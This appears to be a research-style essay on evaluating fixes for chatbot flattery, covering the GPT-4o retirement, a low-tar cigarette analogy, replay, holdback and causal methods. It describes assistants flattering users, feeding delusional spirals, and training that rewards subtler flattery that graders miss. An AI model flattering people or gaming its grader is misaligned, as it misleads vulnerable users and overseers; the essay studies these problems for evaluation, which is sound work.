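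If Lai is right, a developer could reduce the pressure to reverse a fix by giving notice and leaving the old model available for a while. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o in February 2026. According to Wu, posting then reached its highest level of the period, well above an ordinary week, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. The notice evidently didn't prevent a protest, though it may have made the protest easier for OpenAI to withstand.

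Other things had changed since August too. OpenAI said that nearly all use had moved to GPT-5.2, so fewer customers could threaten to leave over GPT-4o. Futurism reported that the company also faced nearly a dozen lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had drawn people into delusional or suicidal spirals, though OpenAI didn't give the lawsuits as a reason. Whatever the explanation, the volume of protest was a poor predictor of whether it would succeed.

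Some users urged OpenAI to add more waivers in exchange for keeping GPT-4o available. This would have addressed part of the company's legal risk, and it is a reasonable offer from users who understand and accept the danger. But Futurism's earlier reporting on mental health crises found that people in the middle of a delusion often don't recognise it. The man with the prime numbers, for example, would probably sign a waiver because he doesn't think the warning applies to him.

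### Protests over later changes

OpenAI faced similar complaints again after it announced in late November 2026 that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. ASCII.jp found people thinking of cancelling their subscriptions, and others who called GPT-5.6 a creative partner or compared its retirement to losing a friend.

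These reactions make it harder to interpret the campaign for GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-5.6 under a general policy, not to stop it flattering people, yet users described the loss in similar terms. People may become attached to whichever model they are used to. If so, grief over GPT-4o doesn't by itself show that users missed its flattery. GPT-5.6 may also have flattered people in ways its users liked, and a few quoted posts can't rule that out.

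Users are also protesting a change to ChatGPT itself. The app has had separate modes, Chat for conversation and Work for getting tasks done. *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* (Mangalam, 2026) reported on 2 November that OpenAI planned to combine them. The company began later that month with a small group of Pro subscribers, and *ChatGPT users may hit limits faster as OpenAI combines Chat and Work* (Mint, 2026) reports that more users will get a shared usage allowance in December.

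Some of the first people to get the merged version of ChatGPT said it always behaved like Work mode. One of them, quoted in the title of TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’*, complained that it had become a standard assistant that kept offering options. This suggests that standing instructions can lose their effect when a developer changes the product, even if nobody deletes them. Others found that choosing the model called "Latest" in the menu brings back something like the old Chat mode. At the end of November it wasn't clear whether OpenAI would keep that option.

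TechRadar's writer asked both Work mode and Chat mode "How are you?" Work mode gave a polite sentence, while Chat mode added an emoji, a joke about AI news and a question in return. The replies differed in warmth, but they don't show which mode flatters people more.

OpenAI didn't present the merger as a way to reduce flattery or any other behaviour, so it isn't a fix in the sense used here, and people who choose "Latest" aren't rebuilding a loop. The episode may still be a useful comparison, because it can help show how many users complain, look for workarounds or leave when a developer changes something for ordinary product reasons. An evaluator who attributes every departure after a fix to the loss of the target behaviour will overestimate how many users left because of it.

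People in the same protest can have different motives for leaving. Another user quoted by TechRadar was looking for alternatives mainly because conversations with the stronger models would now count against the same allowance as work tasks. According to Mint, only chats with the faster Instant model remain unlimited, and this user didn't trust its answers. Switching to Claude wouldn't necessarily avoid a combined app, because Anthropic merged its chat and work products in September.

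## Why a fall in the measured behaviour may not show success

After a fix, a developer can usually point to a number that has gone down, such as the share of replies that a grading program marks as flattering. It is tempting to conclude that the fix has ended the loop of flattery and slanted requests. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

- The measured rate of the target behaviour fell.
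- The measure covers the conversations that matter.
- Users didn't change what they do in ways the measure misses.
- People who left the service didn't take the behaviour with them.
- The fall will last.

The developer's number alone supports only the first of these premises. Even if all five are true, they don't fully support the conclusion. People would get less flattery on average and would go on getting less, but a few users could still be in a feedback loop as strong as before. Ruling that out requires checking whether the assistant's replies still make later requests more slanted.

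A test can fail to cover some of the behaviour. A test of single questions misses flattery that builds up over a long chat, and a count within conversations misses people who open a new chat and try again. Test prompts also go out of date. If the test asks "Was I wrong?" but the man who quarrelled with his sister now asks for a letter that assumes he was right, the test no longer resembles his use.

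### Low-tar cigarettes

For decades, American laboratories measured tar with a machine that smoked every brand the same way, taking a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff size and timing arbitrarily in the 1930s. According to the US National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), the sales-weighted average reading fell from 21.6 mg of tar in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997.

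People smoked differently from the machine. Across 32 studies, their puffs averaged 43 ml and came about every 34 seconds. Many low-tar brands also had holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. The holes stayed open in the machine, but smokers could cover them with their lips or fingers, and most didn't know they were there. Taping over half the holes on a cigarette rated at 4.4 mg of tar raised the machine's reading to 7.0 mg, and covering all of them raised it to 12.6 mg.

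Smokers could also draw harder. If a share v of each puff is air from the holes, the puff has to grow by a fraction v/(1 − v) to contain as much smoke as before. For a Marlboro Light, v was 23%, so a puff of 45 ml instead of 35 ml was enough. For a brand with 83% air, the puff would have to be 206 ml, which is impractical, so the smoker would need other methods as well.

To find out how much nicotine people really took in, researchers measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from it. Zacny and Stitzer (1988) switched smokers from cigarettes rated at 1.0 mg of nicotine to ones rated at 0.4 mg. Cotinine should have fallen by 60% if they had smoked as before, but it fell by only 25%, from 252 to 188 ng/ml. That is an offset share of 58%. The National Cancer Institute uses a different formula, which compares proportional changes:

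C = 1 − [log(marker₂) − log(marker₁)] / [log(yield₂) − log(yield₁)]

Here the markers are the cotinine levels before and after the switch, and the yields are the machine's readings. For the same smokers, C is 68%. Two evaluators could therefore report quite different offsets from the same data about an assistant because they used different scales.

Benowitz and Jacob (1984) show that a before-and-after comparison can mislead even when it measures people directly. They switched 11 smokers on a hospital ward from their own brands to Camel, rated at 1.0 mg of nicotine, and True, rated at 0.4 mg, for four days each. Nicotine intake fell by about a third on both, although Camels were about as strong as the smokers' usual brands. Anyone who had tested only True would have attributed the fall to the weaker cigarette.

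Researchers disagree about whether smokers make up the whole difference. The National Cancer Institute found that compensation grows as people learn to smoke a new brand, and concluded that those who switch by choice compensate completely for nicotine. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake as expected*, a study of Japanese men, found only partial compensation. Judging by the nicotine yields on the packets, smokers of the weakest cigarettes should have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine as smokers of the strongest, but they had a little over half as much cotinine in their urine. The study may understate or overstate compensation, because the men had chosen their own brands and those who picked weak ones may have wanted a different amount of nicotine.

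A more realistic test can remove much of the apparent benefit. In *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, Winnall, Haynes and colleagues (2024) tested 24 varieties of Australian cigarette on a smoking machine, using both the old settings and a newer protocol that takes 55 ml puffs every 30 seconds and blocks all the filter's ventilation holes. Tar readings were 268% higher under the newer protocol, and brands with more ventilation no longer had significantly lower readings. The protocol itself partly causes the second result, since ventilation can't dilute the smoke when the holes are blocked. Smokers vary, so no single setting can represent them all.

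Disease didn't fall as expected when the readings fell. Smokers' risk of lung cancer was higher in the later of two large American studies that began more than 20 years apart, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long people had smoked. *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma* (Song, Benowitz and colleagues, 2017) cites the US Surgeon General's conclusion that changes in cigarette design had increased one type of lung cancer. So the design changes may themselves have done harm, as in Romania.

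A fixed-prompt test, which puts the same prepared prompts to the old and the new model, has the same weakness as the smoking machine. It can measure the direct effect accurately and still be a poor guide to what people get once they change their requests. But we can't infer from the cigarette case how large the gap between the test result and what people get is for an assistant. Most smokers are addicted to nicotine, whereas many users don't care whether an assistant flatters them. Tobacco companies also designed cigarettes to give low readings on the machine and full doses to smokers, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did anything similar.

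A developer could still get a similar result without intending to. Tobacco companies found that smokers abandoned cigarettes that really delivered less nicotine, so the brands that survived were those that had low readings on the test machine and still satisfied smokers. If a developer keeps the model versions that score well on a flattery test and also keep users happy, it may select models that users can easily steer back to flattery.

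### Detectors, departures and denominators

The measured rate can fall because the grading program misses more of the behaviour. Suppose 20% of replies flatter the user both before and after a fix. Before the fix, the model called people geniuses, and the program caught 90% of the flattering replies. After the fix, the model tells people they have thought about the matter more carefully than most, and the program catches only 30%. The measured rate falls from 18% to 6%, although the true rate is still 20%.

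This is more likely if the developer also uses the grader in training, because training then rewards flattery that the grader misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary published on LessWrong, raises this worry about GPT-5 but accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reported in September 2026 that users found recent versions less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o, but asked whether the flattery had only become harder to spot. One safeguard is to measure what a reply endorses instead of how it sounds, as Cheng and colleagues did when they checked whether models sided with people whom a Reddit community had blamed.

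The rate can also fall because users leave. Suppose 95 ordinary users each have 100 conversations a month, and the assistant flatters them in 10% of these. Five heavy users each have 400, and it flatters them in 80%. The overall rate is 22%. If the five heavy users leave, the rate drops to 10%, even though the assistant treats everyone who stayed as it did before. If those five find another assistant that flatters them as much, the total amount of flattery hasn't changed.

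New users can also lower the measured share of flattering replies, because they add to the total number of replies. If a service attracts millions of people who only want recipes, that share will fall even if nobody has left a loop. A developer can guard against this by also reporting the number of people affected and tracking the users who were there before the fix.

An evaluator who measures in the first week may miss workarounds because users have not yet discovered the tone controls or copied somebody's instructions. But early results can also be too pessimistic, because some users will protest and experiment for a few weeks and then get used to the new replies. This is what happens in the version of the steering model where the wanted level drifts down. The developer may also change the model, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 warmer eight days after launch.

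### What OpenAI's reported reductions test

OpenAI published two kinds of evidence about flattery on the day it launched GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad reply, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI also ran early A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, and graded a random sample of the replies. With GPT-5, flattery was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

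OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a 3 October update to how the default model responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more of the test scores. OpenAI reports these scores as the share of acceptable replies, which rose from 27% to 93% for mental health, for example. The table shows them as falls in the share of unacceptable replies, to make them comparable with the other figures.

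| Fall in undesired replies | Prepared prompts, graded by a program | Live traffic | Difficult conversations, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 64% | 69% (free), 75% (paid) | not reported |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | about 80% | 42% |

The flattery figures and the clinicians' ratings compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, while the rest compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version. OpenAI's wording suggests that the self-harm figure in the third column comes from live traffic, but the company doesn't say so. It credits other new safeguards as well as the model for that result.

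Results on the prepared prompts show little beyond the fact that the model changed. OpenAI built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any different model would probably have done better on them. This may be why the falls on those two tests are larger than the falls in live traffic. The gap between 90% and 65% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the change users undid.

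The live figures are better evidence about the conversations that matter, but they depend on OpenAI finding those conversations. OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and said that its detection has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The detection can also miss people who choose their words carefully. OpenAI had begun to send some sensitive messages to a different model, whichever one the user had selected, so anyone who disliked the switch had a reason to avoid the words that triggered it. OpenAI also did not say whether the live figures include messages that the router had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

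Flattery fell slightly more in live traffic than on the fixed prompts. If users had quickly restored much of it, we would expect a smaller fall in live traffic, so this is some evidence that they didn't. The evidence is weak because a score on selected messages and a rate in ordinary traffic are different quantities. The A/B tests also took place before the launch, when OpenAI hadn't yet taken GPT-4o away from anyone outside the tests and users had had little time to share workarounds.

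The graders may also be unreliable. OpenAI used a flattery score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and it didn't say whether the same grader produced the published results. The clinicians' ratings are more independent, and they show the smallest reductions. That could mean the automatic graders were too generous, but the clinicians judged difficult cases, used a different older model for comparison, and agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

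These figures don't measure whether the behaviour continued elsewhere among people who left, or whether the reductions lasted. OpenAI published the October results 24 days after the update. It warned that its estimates of how common these conversations are could change as users' behaviour changes, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

A 2026 update from OpenAI describes "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or harm to others that become clear only over time. In internal testing, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This is relevant to whether users work around a change, since people who don't notice it have no reason to. But the test covered everyday chats, and the users most likely to notice a difference are those in the sensitive conversations that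 the summaries are for.

### The 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that "only 0.1% of users" still chose the model each day. Whether this figure shows that few people missed the old behaviour depends largely on who could choose the model and whom OpenAI counted as a user.

OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying customers in August 2025, and its January statement mentions feedback from Plus and Pro subscribers, so free users probably couldn't select it. OpenAI didn't define the denominator of its 0.1% figure, and the public record doesn't settle what it was. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT that day, most of those people may have been unable to choose GPT-4o. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of them had access. Then 2% of the people who could choose the model did so, which is 20 times the published figure. If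 OpenAI counted only paying users, 0.1% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so.

The words "each day" also make the group look smaller. If a typical GPT-4o user opened it two days a week, a daily share of 0.1% would be about 0.35% over the week, given the same total number of users. Even 0.1% can be a lot of people. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 0.1% of that is 500,000. This is only a rough guide, because the count was nine months old by January and was weekly, not daily.

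OpenAI has treated groups of this size as important elsewhere. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and it had retrained its default model partly for their sake. These users aren't necessarily the people who chose GPT-4o, but a harm that affects so few users could easily be confined to the 0.1%.

The figure also measures which model people selected, not how that model behaved. It leaves out anyone who had moved to another service, used GPT-4o through the API, or written instructions to make GPT-5.2 sound like it, but includes people who used GPT-4o for work and had no interest in flattery. The figure supports OpenAI's narrower claim that the vast majority of use had moved to the newer model, but it can't show that those who moved were getting less of the target behaviour.

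### Does a fix still protect people who never ask for flattery?

A developer could accept all these objections and reply that the fix was meant for users who don't try to restore the flattery. Most people probably never write an instruction or join a campaign. If the default flatters them less, they are better off, even if a determined minority brings the flattery back. On this view, the low-tar comparison is misleading because a smoking machine has no counterpart to the many users who keep the default.

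This is a good reply, and the steering model supports it for averages. Suppose the default falls from 0.8 to 0.2, 95% of users do nothing, and the other 5% steer back to 0.6. The average still falls by 0.58, which is 97% of the direct effect of 0.6. But the harm may be less evenly spread than the flattery. If the 5% originally suffered half of all the harm, and each person's harm is proportional to the level they get, then total harm falls by 50%, compared with 75% if nobody had steered. The fix is still worth having, but the developer would be wrong to call the problem nearly solved.

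To show that the fix protects people who never sought the behaviour, the developer needs evidence that they now get less of it. A lower average isn't enough, since it could also result from users leaving or the detector missing more cases. The developer should identify these people from what they did before the fix. If it picks those who changed nothing afterwards, it will leave out everyone who changed how they used the assistant in response to the fix, and the protected group will look larger than it is. Keeping some users on the old model would give a fairer comparison.

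Showing success also requires evidence that less flattery benefits ordinary users. Cheng and colleagues found that a single flattering conversation made participants less willing to apologise, and most of them presumably hadn't come looking for praise. That makes a benefit for ordinary users plausible. A direct test would measure whether people who talk to the less flattering default are more willing to make amends, or whether their later requests become less slanted.

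People who joined after the fix would be especially useful for studying loops, because they never had the old replies and so have little reason to restore them. If fewer of them drift from asking whether they were wrong to assuming that they were right, the lower default is probably preventing new loops, even if it doesn't help people already in one, such as the man who believes in his prime numbers. The developer would need to compare them with earlier newcomers who used the assistant for similar things, because the kind of person who joins may have changed.

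The fix could leave these users worse off. Many smokers switched to low-tar brands instead of quitting because they believed those brands were safer. Similarly, if a developer announces that it has dealt with flattery, but the assistant now flatters users in ways they don't notice, they may trust it more than they did when its praise was crude enough to put them off.

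## Separating the effect of a fix from the users' response

To find out how much of a fix users undo, an evaluator has to test the requests they write after it as well as their old ones. Let B(m, p) be the rate of the target behaviour when model m answers prompts p. The total change, B(new, new prompts) − B(old, old prompts), equals

[B(new, old prompts) − B(old, old prompts)] + [B(new, new prompts) − B(new, old prompts)]

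The first bracket is the direct effect and the second is the users' response. The offset share is the users' response divided by the direct effect, with the sign reversed.

Ordinary traffic gives B(old, old prompts) before the fix and B(new, new prompts) after it. B(new, old prompts) never occurs in normal use, so the evaluator has to measure it with a replay, which runs recorded prompts on a model version other than the one users wrote them for.

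The rates below are invented. They describe users who respond to a fix by adding that they need someone on their side, as the man who quarrelled with his sister did.

| Rate of flattery | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| New model | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The direct effect is −0.60 and the users' response is +0.40, so the offset share is two thirds.

The result depends on the order of the two steps. Suppose the evaluator changes the prompts first, then the model. On the old model, the new prompts raise the rate by only 0.05, because that model already flattered these users most of the time. Changing the model then lowers the rate by 0.25. The total is still −0.20, but the offset share is now 20%. The added sentence makes a large difference only on the new model, and each calculation includes that joint effect in whichever step comes second.

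The original order fits the definition of the direct effect, which is the change if users behaved exactly as before. The reverse order is useful to a developer who is considering withdrawing the fix. People wouldn't drop their new habits immediately, so the rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.85, which is higher than before the fix.

### An experiment with image generators

The method comes from *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025), a study by Jahani, Manning and colleagues of how people adjust to a better model. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online and kept 1,893 for the analysis. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator: DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had.

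Each participant had 25 minutes to recreate one of 15 target images and had to submit at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8. The generator had no memory of earlier prompts. Because the same prompt can produce different pictures, the researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used software to measure their average similarity to the target.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, a gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Some weeks later, the researchers ran the prompts from both groups on both models, all at the same time so that any gradual change in the models wouldn't distort the comparison.

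Moving the DALL-E 2 users' prompts to DALL-E 3 raised the score by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when using DALL-E 3. But those prompts raised DALL-E 2's score by only 0.0020, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. If the prompts are changed before the model, they account for about 12% of the gain and the model for 88%. Longer descriptions seem to help only if the model can follow them.

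The experiment measured the model's part of the gain more precisely than the prompts' part. The model's part compares the same prompts on two models, which cancels out differences between people, while the prompts' part compares different people. The reported p-value of 0.024 for the prompts' part implies a plausible range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, so changed prompts could have contributed very little or most of the gain. Someone evaluating a fix will likewise find the direct effect easier to estimate precisely than the users' response.

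In the experiment, people who were bad at the task seemed to gain about as much from adapting their prompts as people who were good at it, so working around a fix may not require much skill. GPT-4's silent rewriting of prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because it often added details or changed what people meant. Anything else a developer puts between the user and the model, such as a system prompt, might similarly weaken a workaround. A replay should therefore go through the whole product, not just the model.

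The participants wanted better images and the upgrade provided them, so the new model and the changed prompts both raised the score. If users dislike a fix, their changes would work against it. The experiment shows that people can adapt substantially within 25 minutes, but its 49% figure does not estimate how much flattery users would restore.

### Replaying chat conversations

OpenAI has since used replay on chat models at a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had another model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including encouragement of emotional reliance.

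They wanted to forecast, before a new model's release, how often it would misbehave. Such a forecast estimates B(new, old prompts). After GPT-5.4 came out, they also had it answer messages from its own conversations. Comparing its misbehaviour rate on these messages with its rate on messages from the GPT-5.2 period approximates the users' response. In the category with the largest difference, the rate changed by a factor of about 2.5.

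A careless calculation can give misleading results, as the figures for emotional reliance show. GPT-5.2's rate in live traffic was 12.6 per 100,000 replies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6, but the actual rate was 32.1. The formula therefore gives a direct effect of −2.0, a users' response of +21.5 and an offset share above 1,000%.

The actual rate was three times the forecast, but changed conversations can explain a factor of 2.5 at most. Some of the gap must come from differences between the test environment and the real product. Williams and colleagues found that such differences caused most of their largest errors. They also affect the calculation, which subtracts a rate in live traffic from a rate in a test. An evaluator should therefore run every combination of model and prompts through the same system, as Jahani and colleagues did. When the direct effect is close to zero, the evaluator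 should report the two brackets separately, because dividing by a tiny number makes the offset share meaningless.

Outside researchers can do part of this work with public logs. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations and predicted, correctly 64% of the time, which of two GPT-5-series models would do better in a given category. This method can give a rough idea of a fix's direct effect, but not of how users respond to a recent fix, because people wrote those messages in 2023 and 2024.

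A developer can sometimes calculate before launch how much the users' response could change the rate. Li (2026) proves in *When Both Sides Adapt* that changed prompts can't move the rate by more than the share of prompts that shift from one type to another, multiplied by the gap between the new model's highest and lowest rates across the types. Suppose the new model flatters people in reply to 10% of even-handed questions and 50% of slanted requests. If a fifth of all prompts shift, the rate can rise by at most 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If the direct effect is −0.30, the offset share is at most 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%.

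Li suggests estimating the shift from earlier releases, but an unpopular fix could cause a larger shift. The limit also fails if the request types are too broad. For example, users might replace mildly slanted requests with extreme ones, and an evaluator who labels both "slanted" would see no shift.

### When the next message depends on the last reply

Replay worked well for the image experiment because each prompt made sense on its own. In a conversation, people respond to what the assistant just wrote. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded "yes" or "that one" can stop making sense when the new assistant has asked a different question.

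Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured a similar problem with coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task by issuing commands and reading the results. Gonuguntla rebuilt the computer's state from partway through each finished run and let either the same model or a different one continue from there. After an early switch to a larger model, only 3% of the originally recorded steps still matched the new run, compared with 27% without a switch. After an early switch to a smaller model, 8% matched, compared with 74% without a switch. Some steps differed even without a switch because the models didn't repeat themselves exactly.

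A person may well ask the same thing after two different replies, so these percentages don't apply to chat users, but the comparison with the unswitched model still applies. An evaluator should also rerun the old model on its own conversations to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply in each conversation to avoid incoherent exchanges, so the earlier replies still came from the old model. If the man's third message asks for a letter to his sister, the new model receives a conversation in which the old one has already told him he was right. If the new model had answered from the start, he might never have asked for the letter. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials. But those forecasts covered all traffic, and a loop that affects few people could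 be missing from them.

This also shows that the definition of the direct effect is ambiguous. "If users went on exactly as before" could mean that they send the same words, or that they keep the same habits of reacting. Suppose the man has always pressed on when the assistant agreed with him and dropped the subject when it didn't. The new model disagrees, so he drops the subject. His habits are the same, but his slanted requests disappear from the log. In a replay, this improvement counts as part of the users' response. If other users are finding workarounds at the same time, the two changes partly cancel out, and the offset share comes out too low.

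Replaying only the first message of each conversation reduces the problem, because the user wrote that message before seeing any reply in that chat. Earlier chats may still have influenced it, and testing only first messages misses flattery that builds up later in a conversation.

A developer can also simulate users with their old habits by training a language model on conversations from before the fix, then have it talk to both versions of the assistant. The difference between the two sets of conversations estimates what the fix would do if people kept reacting as they used to. If the change in live traffic differs from this estimate, that would suggest that users' habits have changed.

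This works only if the simulated users resemble real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. The simulations underestimated the assistant's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an evaluator relying on them could misjudge how a fix affects those groups.

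Simulation also loses an advantage of real experiments, where random assignment makes the two groups alike. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that changing what happens to a simulated user can also change who that user appears to be. For example, a language model playing someone who receives blunt replies may start to write as a more thick-skinned person. The fix would then seem to provoke little resistance only because the simulated user had become someone who wouldn't mind it.

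A simulation that accurately reproduces past users' behaviour may still miss the workarounds that real users find later. Simulated users also don't normally exchange tips. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which sets out when such simulations can replace human experiments, assumes that simulated users don't affect one another. A developer could test a simulation on an earlier fix by checking whether it reproduces what users did afterwards.

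### Keeping some users on the old version

The most direct way to measure what people do is a holdback design, in which the developer releases the fix but keeps a randomly chosen group on the old model. News, holidays and new features affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison. The difference in flattery between the groups is the fix's net effect, after subtracting whatever flattery users have restored.

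A live comparison and a replay therefore measure different things, and Li shows that they can favour different models. In Li's invented example, two models each write usable emails for 90% of routine requests. One of them writes better emails, so its users move on to difficult requests. It handles those better than the other model would, but its overall success rate over two rounds is 81%, compared with 87% for the weaker model, whose users mostly kept to routine requests.

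The same could happen with a fix. If a less flattering assistant earned more trust, people might bring it more family quarrels, where flattery is common. The overall rate of flattery could then rise even if the assistant flattered people less in every kind of conversation. Reporting the rate for each kind of conversation, along with how common each kind is, would reveal this.

The evaluator can get both brackets by combining the holdback group with a replay, running each group's prompts on both models as in the image experiment. One advantage of the holdback group's prompts over prompts from before the launch is that people wrote them in the same weeks as the other group's prompts.

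Staged release is a milder version of this design. The developer might give the fix to 5% of users in the first week, 30% in the third and everyone in the sixth, and use those still waiting as the comparison group. The order has to be random, because if free users get the fix first, any difference between the groups could come from how free and paying users differ. The comparison also ends when the last group gets the fix, which may be before people have finished adapting.

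Comparing all users before and after a launch is the easiest method but the least reliable. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within the life of one model than between models. Changes to the system prompt may have caused some of that variation. In the categories that varied most, the changes between models were larger, so this method might still detect a very big effect. For an ordinary fix, a drop in the week after launch could easily be due to chance.

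#### Shared prompts and second accounts

Random assignment doesn't stop users from talking to each other. Someone with the new model may post a phrase that restores the flattery, and someone in the holdback group may paste it into the old one. Suppose that, in the table at the start of this section, half of the holdback group's prompts come to include the added sentence. On that group's prompts, the old model's rate is then 0.825 and the new model's is 0.40. The direct effect appears to be −0.425 and the users' response +0.20, so the offset share appears to be 47% when it is two thirds. Also replaying prompts from before the launch would help detect this.

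A small first stage can also lead a developer to underestimate the eventual offset. If only 5% of users have the fix, few people are looking for workarounds and there is little reason to write guides. A developer could instead assign whole countries or language communities to one version, so that people who share prompts mostly have the same model. But that leaves far fewer independent units to compare, and people can still share prompts across borders on online forums.

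People with two accounts cause a different error. Suppose a woman finds that her work account has the new model while her personal account still has the old one, so she moves her private conversations to the personal account. The measured rate of flattery falls on the work account and rises on the personal one, which makes the fix look very effective even though she gets as much flattery as before. Assigning people instead of accounts to each model would prevent this, but the developer would have to link accounts through payment details or devices, which would reduce users' privacy. Users who leave for another company's assistant disappear from both groups' records.

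#### How long to wait

Experimenters often discard the first days of a trial to give people time to get used to the change. Li warns that this gives more weight to the period when the two groups' prompts have drifted furthest apart. That suits measuring the long-run result but not the direct effect. Weekly offset shares would be more informative than a single figure, and the developer could keep the holdback group until they level off.

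Feedback also makes the estimates noisier, because one unusual reply can influence the rest of a conversation. In Li's simplified model, g is the product of how strongly users react to replies and how strongly the assistant reacts to users. When g is below 1, feedback multiplies the variance of each user's average over a long conversation by about 1/(1 − g)². For the same precision, an experiment needs roughly four times as many users as it would without feedback when g is 0.5, and 25 times as many when g is 0.8.

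### Is it right to withhold a safety fix?

Users in a holdback group are still exposed to the behaviour that the developer considers harmful. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds, a random holdback group of 100,000 people would include about 150 with possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That is a lot of people to leave exposed, and a sample of 150 is probably still too small to measure the effect on them precisely.

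One argument for withholding a fix from some users is that the developer doesn't yet know whether it works. The low-tar cigarette and Romania's abortion ban show that a well-meant change can do harm that nobody would notice without a comparison. Some users also have to wait in any gradual release, and choosing them at random is no worse for them than choosing them by country or subscription.

But this argument gets weaker as the evidence for the fix gets stronger. Medical researchers face the same problem and usually ask patients for consent. A general clause in a chatbot's terms of service is a poor substitute, especially for someone like the man with the prime numbers, who wouldn't recognise that the old model was harming him. Excluding accounts that show signs of delusion protects some of these people, but then the trial can't measure how the fix affects the users it was mainly for.

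A holdback of a few months seems acceptable for a change in how warmly an assistant praises a novelist's draft. But if the fix is to replies that encourage delusions or self-harm, it is hard to justify keeping anyone on the old model once tests show that the new one is clearly safer. A short staged release in random order, with a rule for stopping early, would still provide some comparison. The developer can also keep the old model for replays after withdrawing it from the public, which puts nobody at risk because no user reads the replies.

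### Testing whether the loop still runs

An offset share measures how much of the behaviour has come back, but not whether the behaviour is reinforcing itself. To determine that, the evaluator has to find out whether a flattering reply still makes the user's next request more slanted. Comparing the requests that follow flattering and unflattering replies won't work, because users who already make slanted requests get more flattery.

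Chance differences between replies to the same message can solve this, much as they helped Kireyev to study refusals. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes taking the message and context that a user actually sent and having the model write a few more replies. The share of these with a given feature, such as flattery, estimates how likely the user was to receive a reply of that kind. Call this share e. Let F be 1 if the actual reply was flattering and 0 if not, and let S be 1 if the user's next request was slanted and 0 if not. A standard estimate of the effect of flattery is the average of

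F × S/e − (1 − F) × S/(1 − e)

If a message had a 25% chance of getting a flattering reply, it got one, and the user's next request was slanted, that conversation counts as 4 because it also represents similar conversations where the reply happened not to be flattering. If e, the estimated chance of a flattering reply, is accurate, the users who got flattery by chance should be similar to those who didn't.

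The extra replies have to come from the same model version with the same memories, settings and system prompt. Whoever grades the next request shouldn't see the reply before it. Flattering replies may also be longer or friendlier, so the estimate could partly reflect length or friendliness. Some people won't send another request, and if flattery keeps more people talking, comparing only those who continue is misleading. It would be safer to count each person's slanted requests over the following week, recording zero for anyone who sends none.

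The method doesn't work if the model flatters a user every time, because there is no chance variation to use. This may be the situation of someone deep in a spiral. A deliberate experiment, such as the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, can avoid this problem. Grading how slanted the participants' own messages became from round to round would test the same link.

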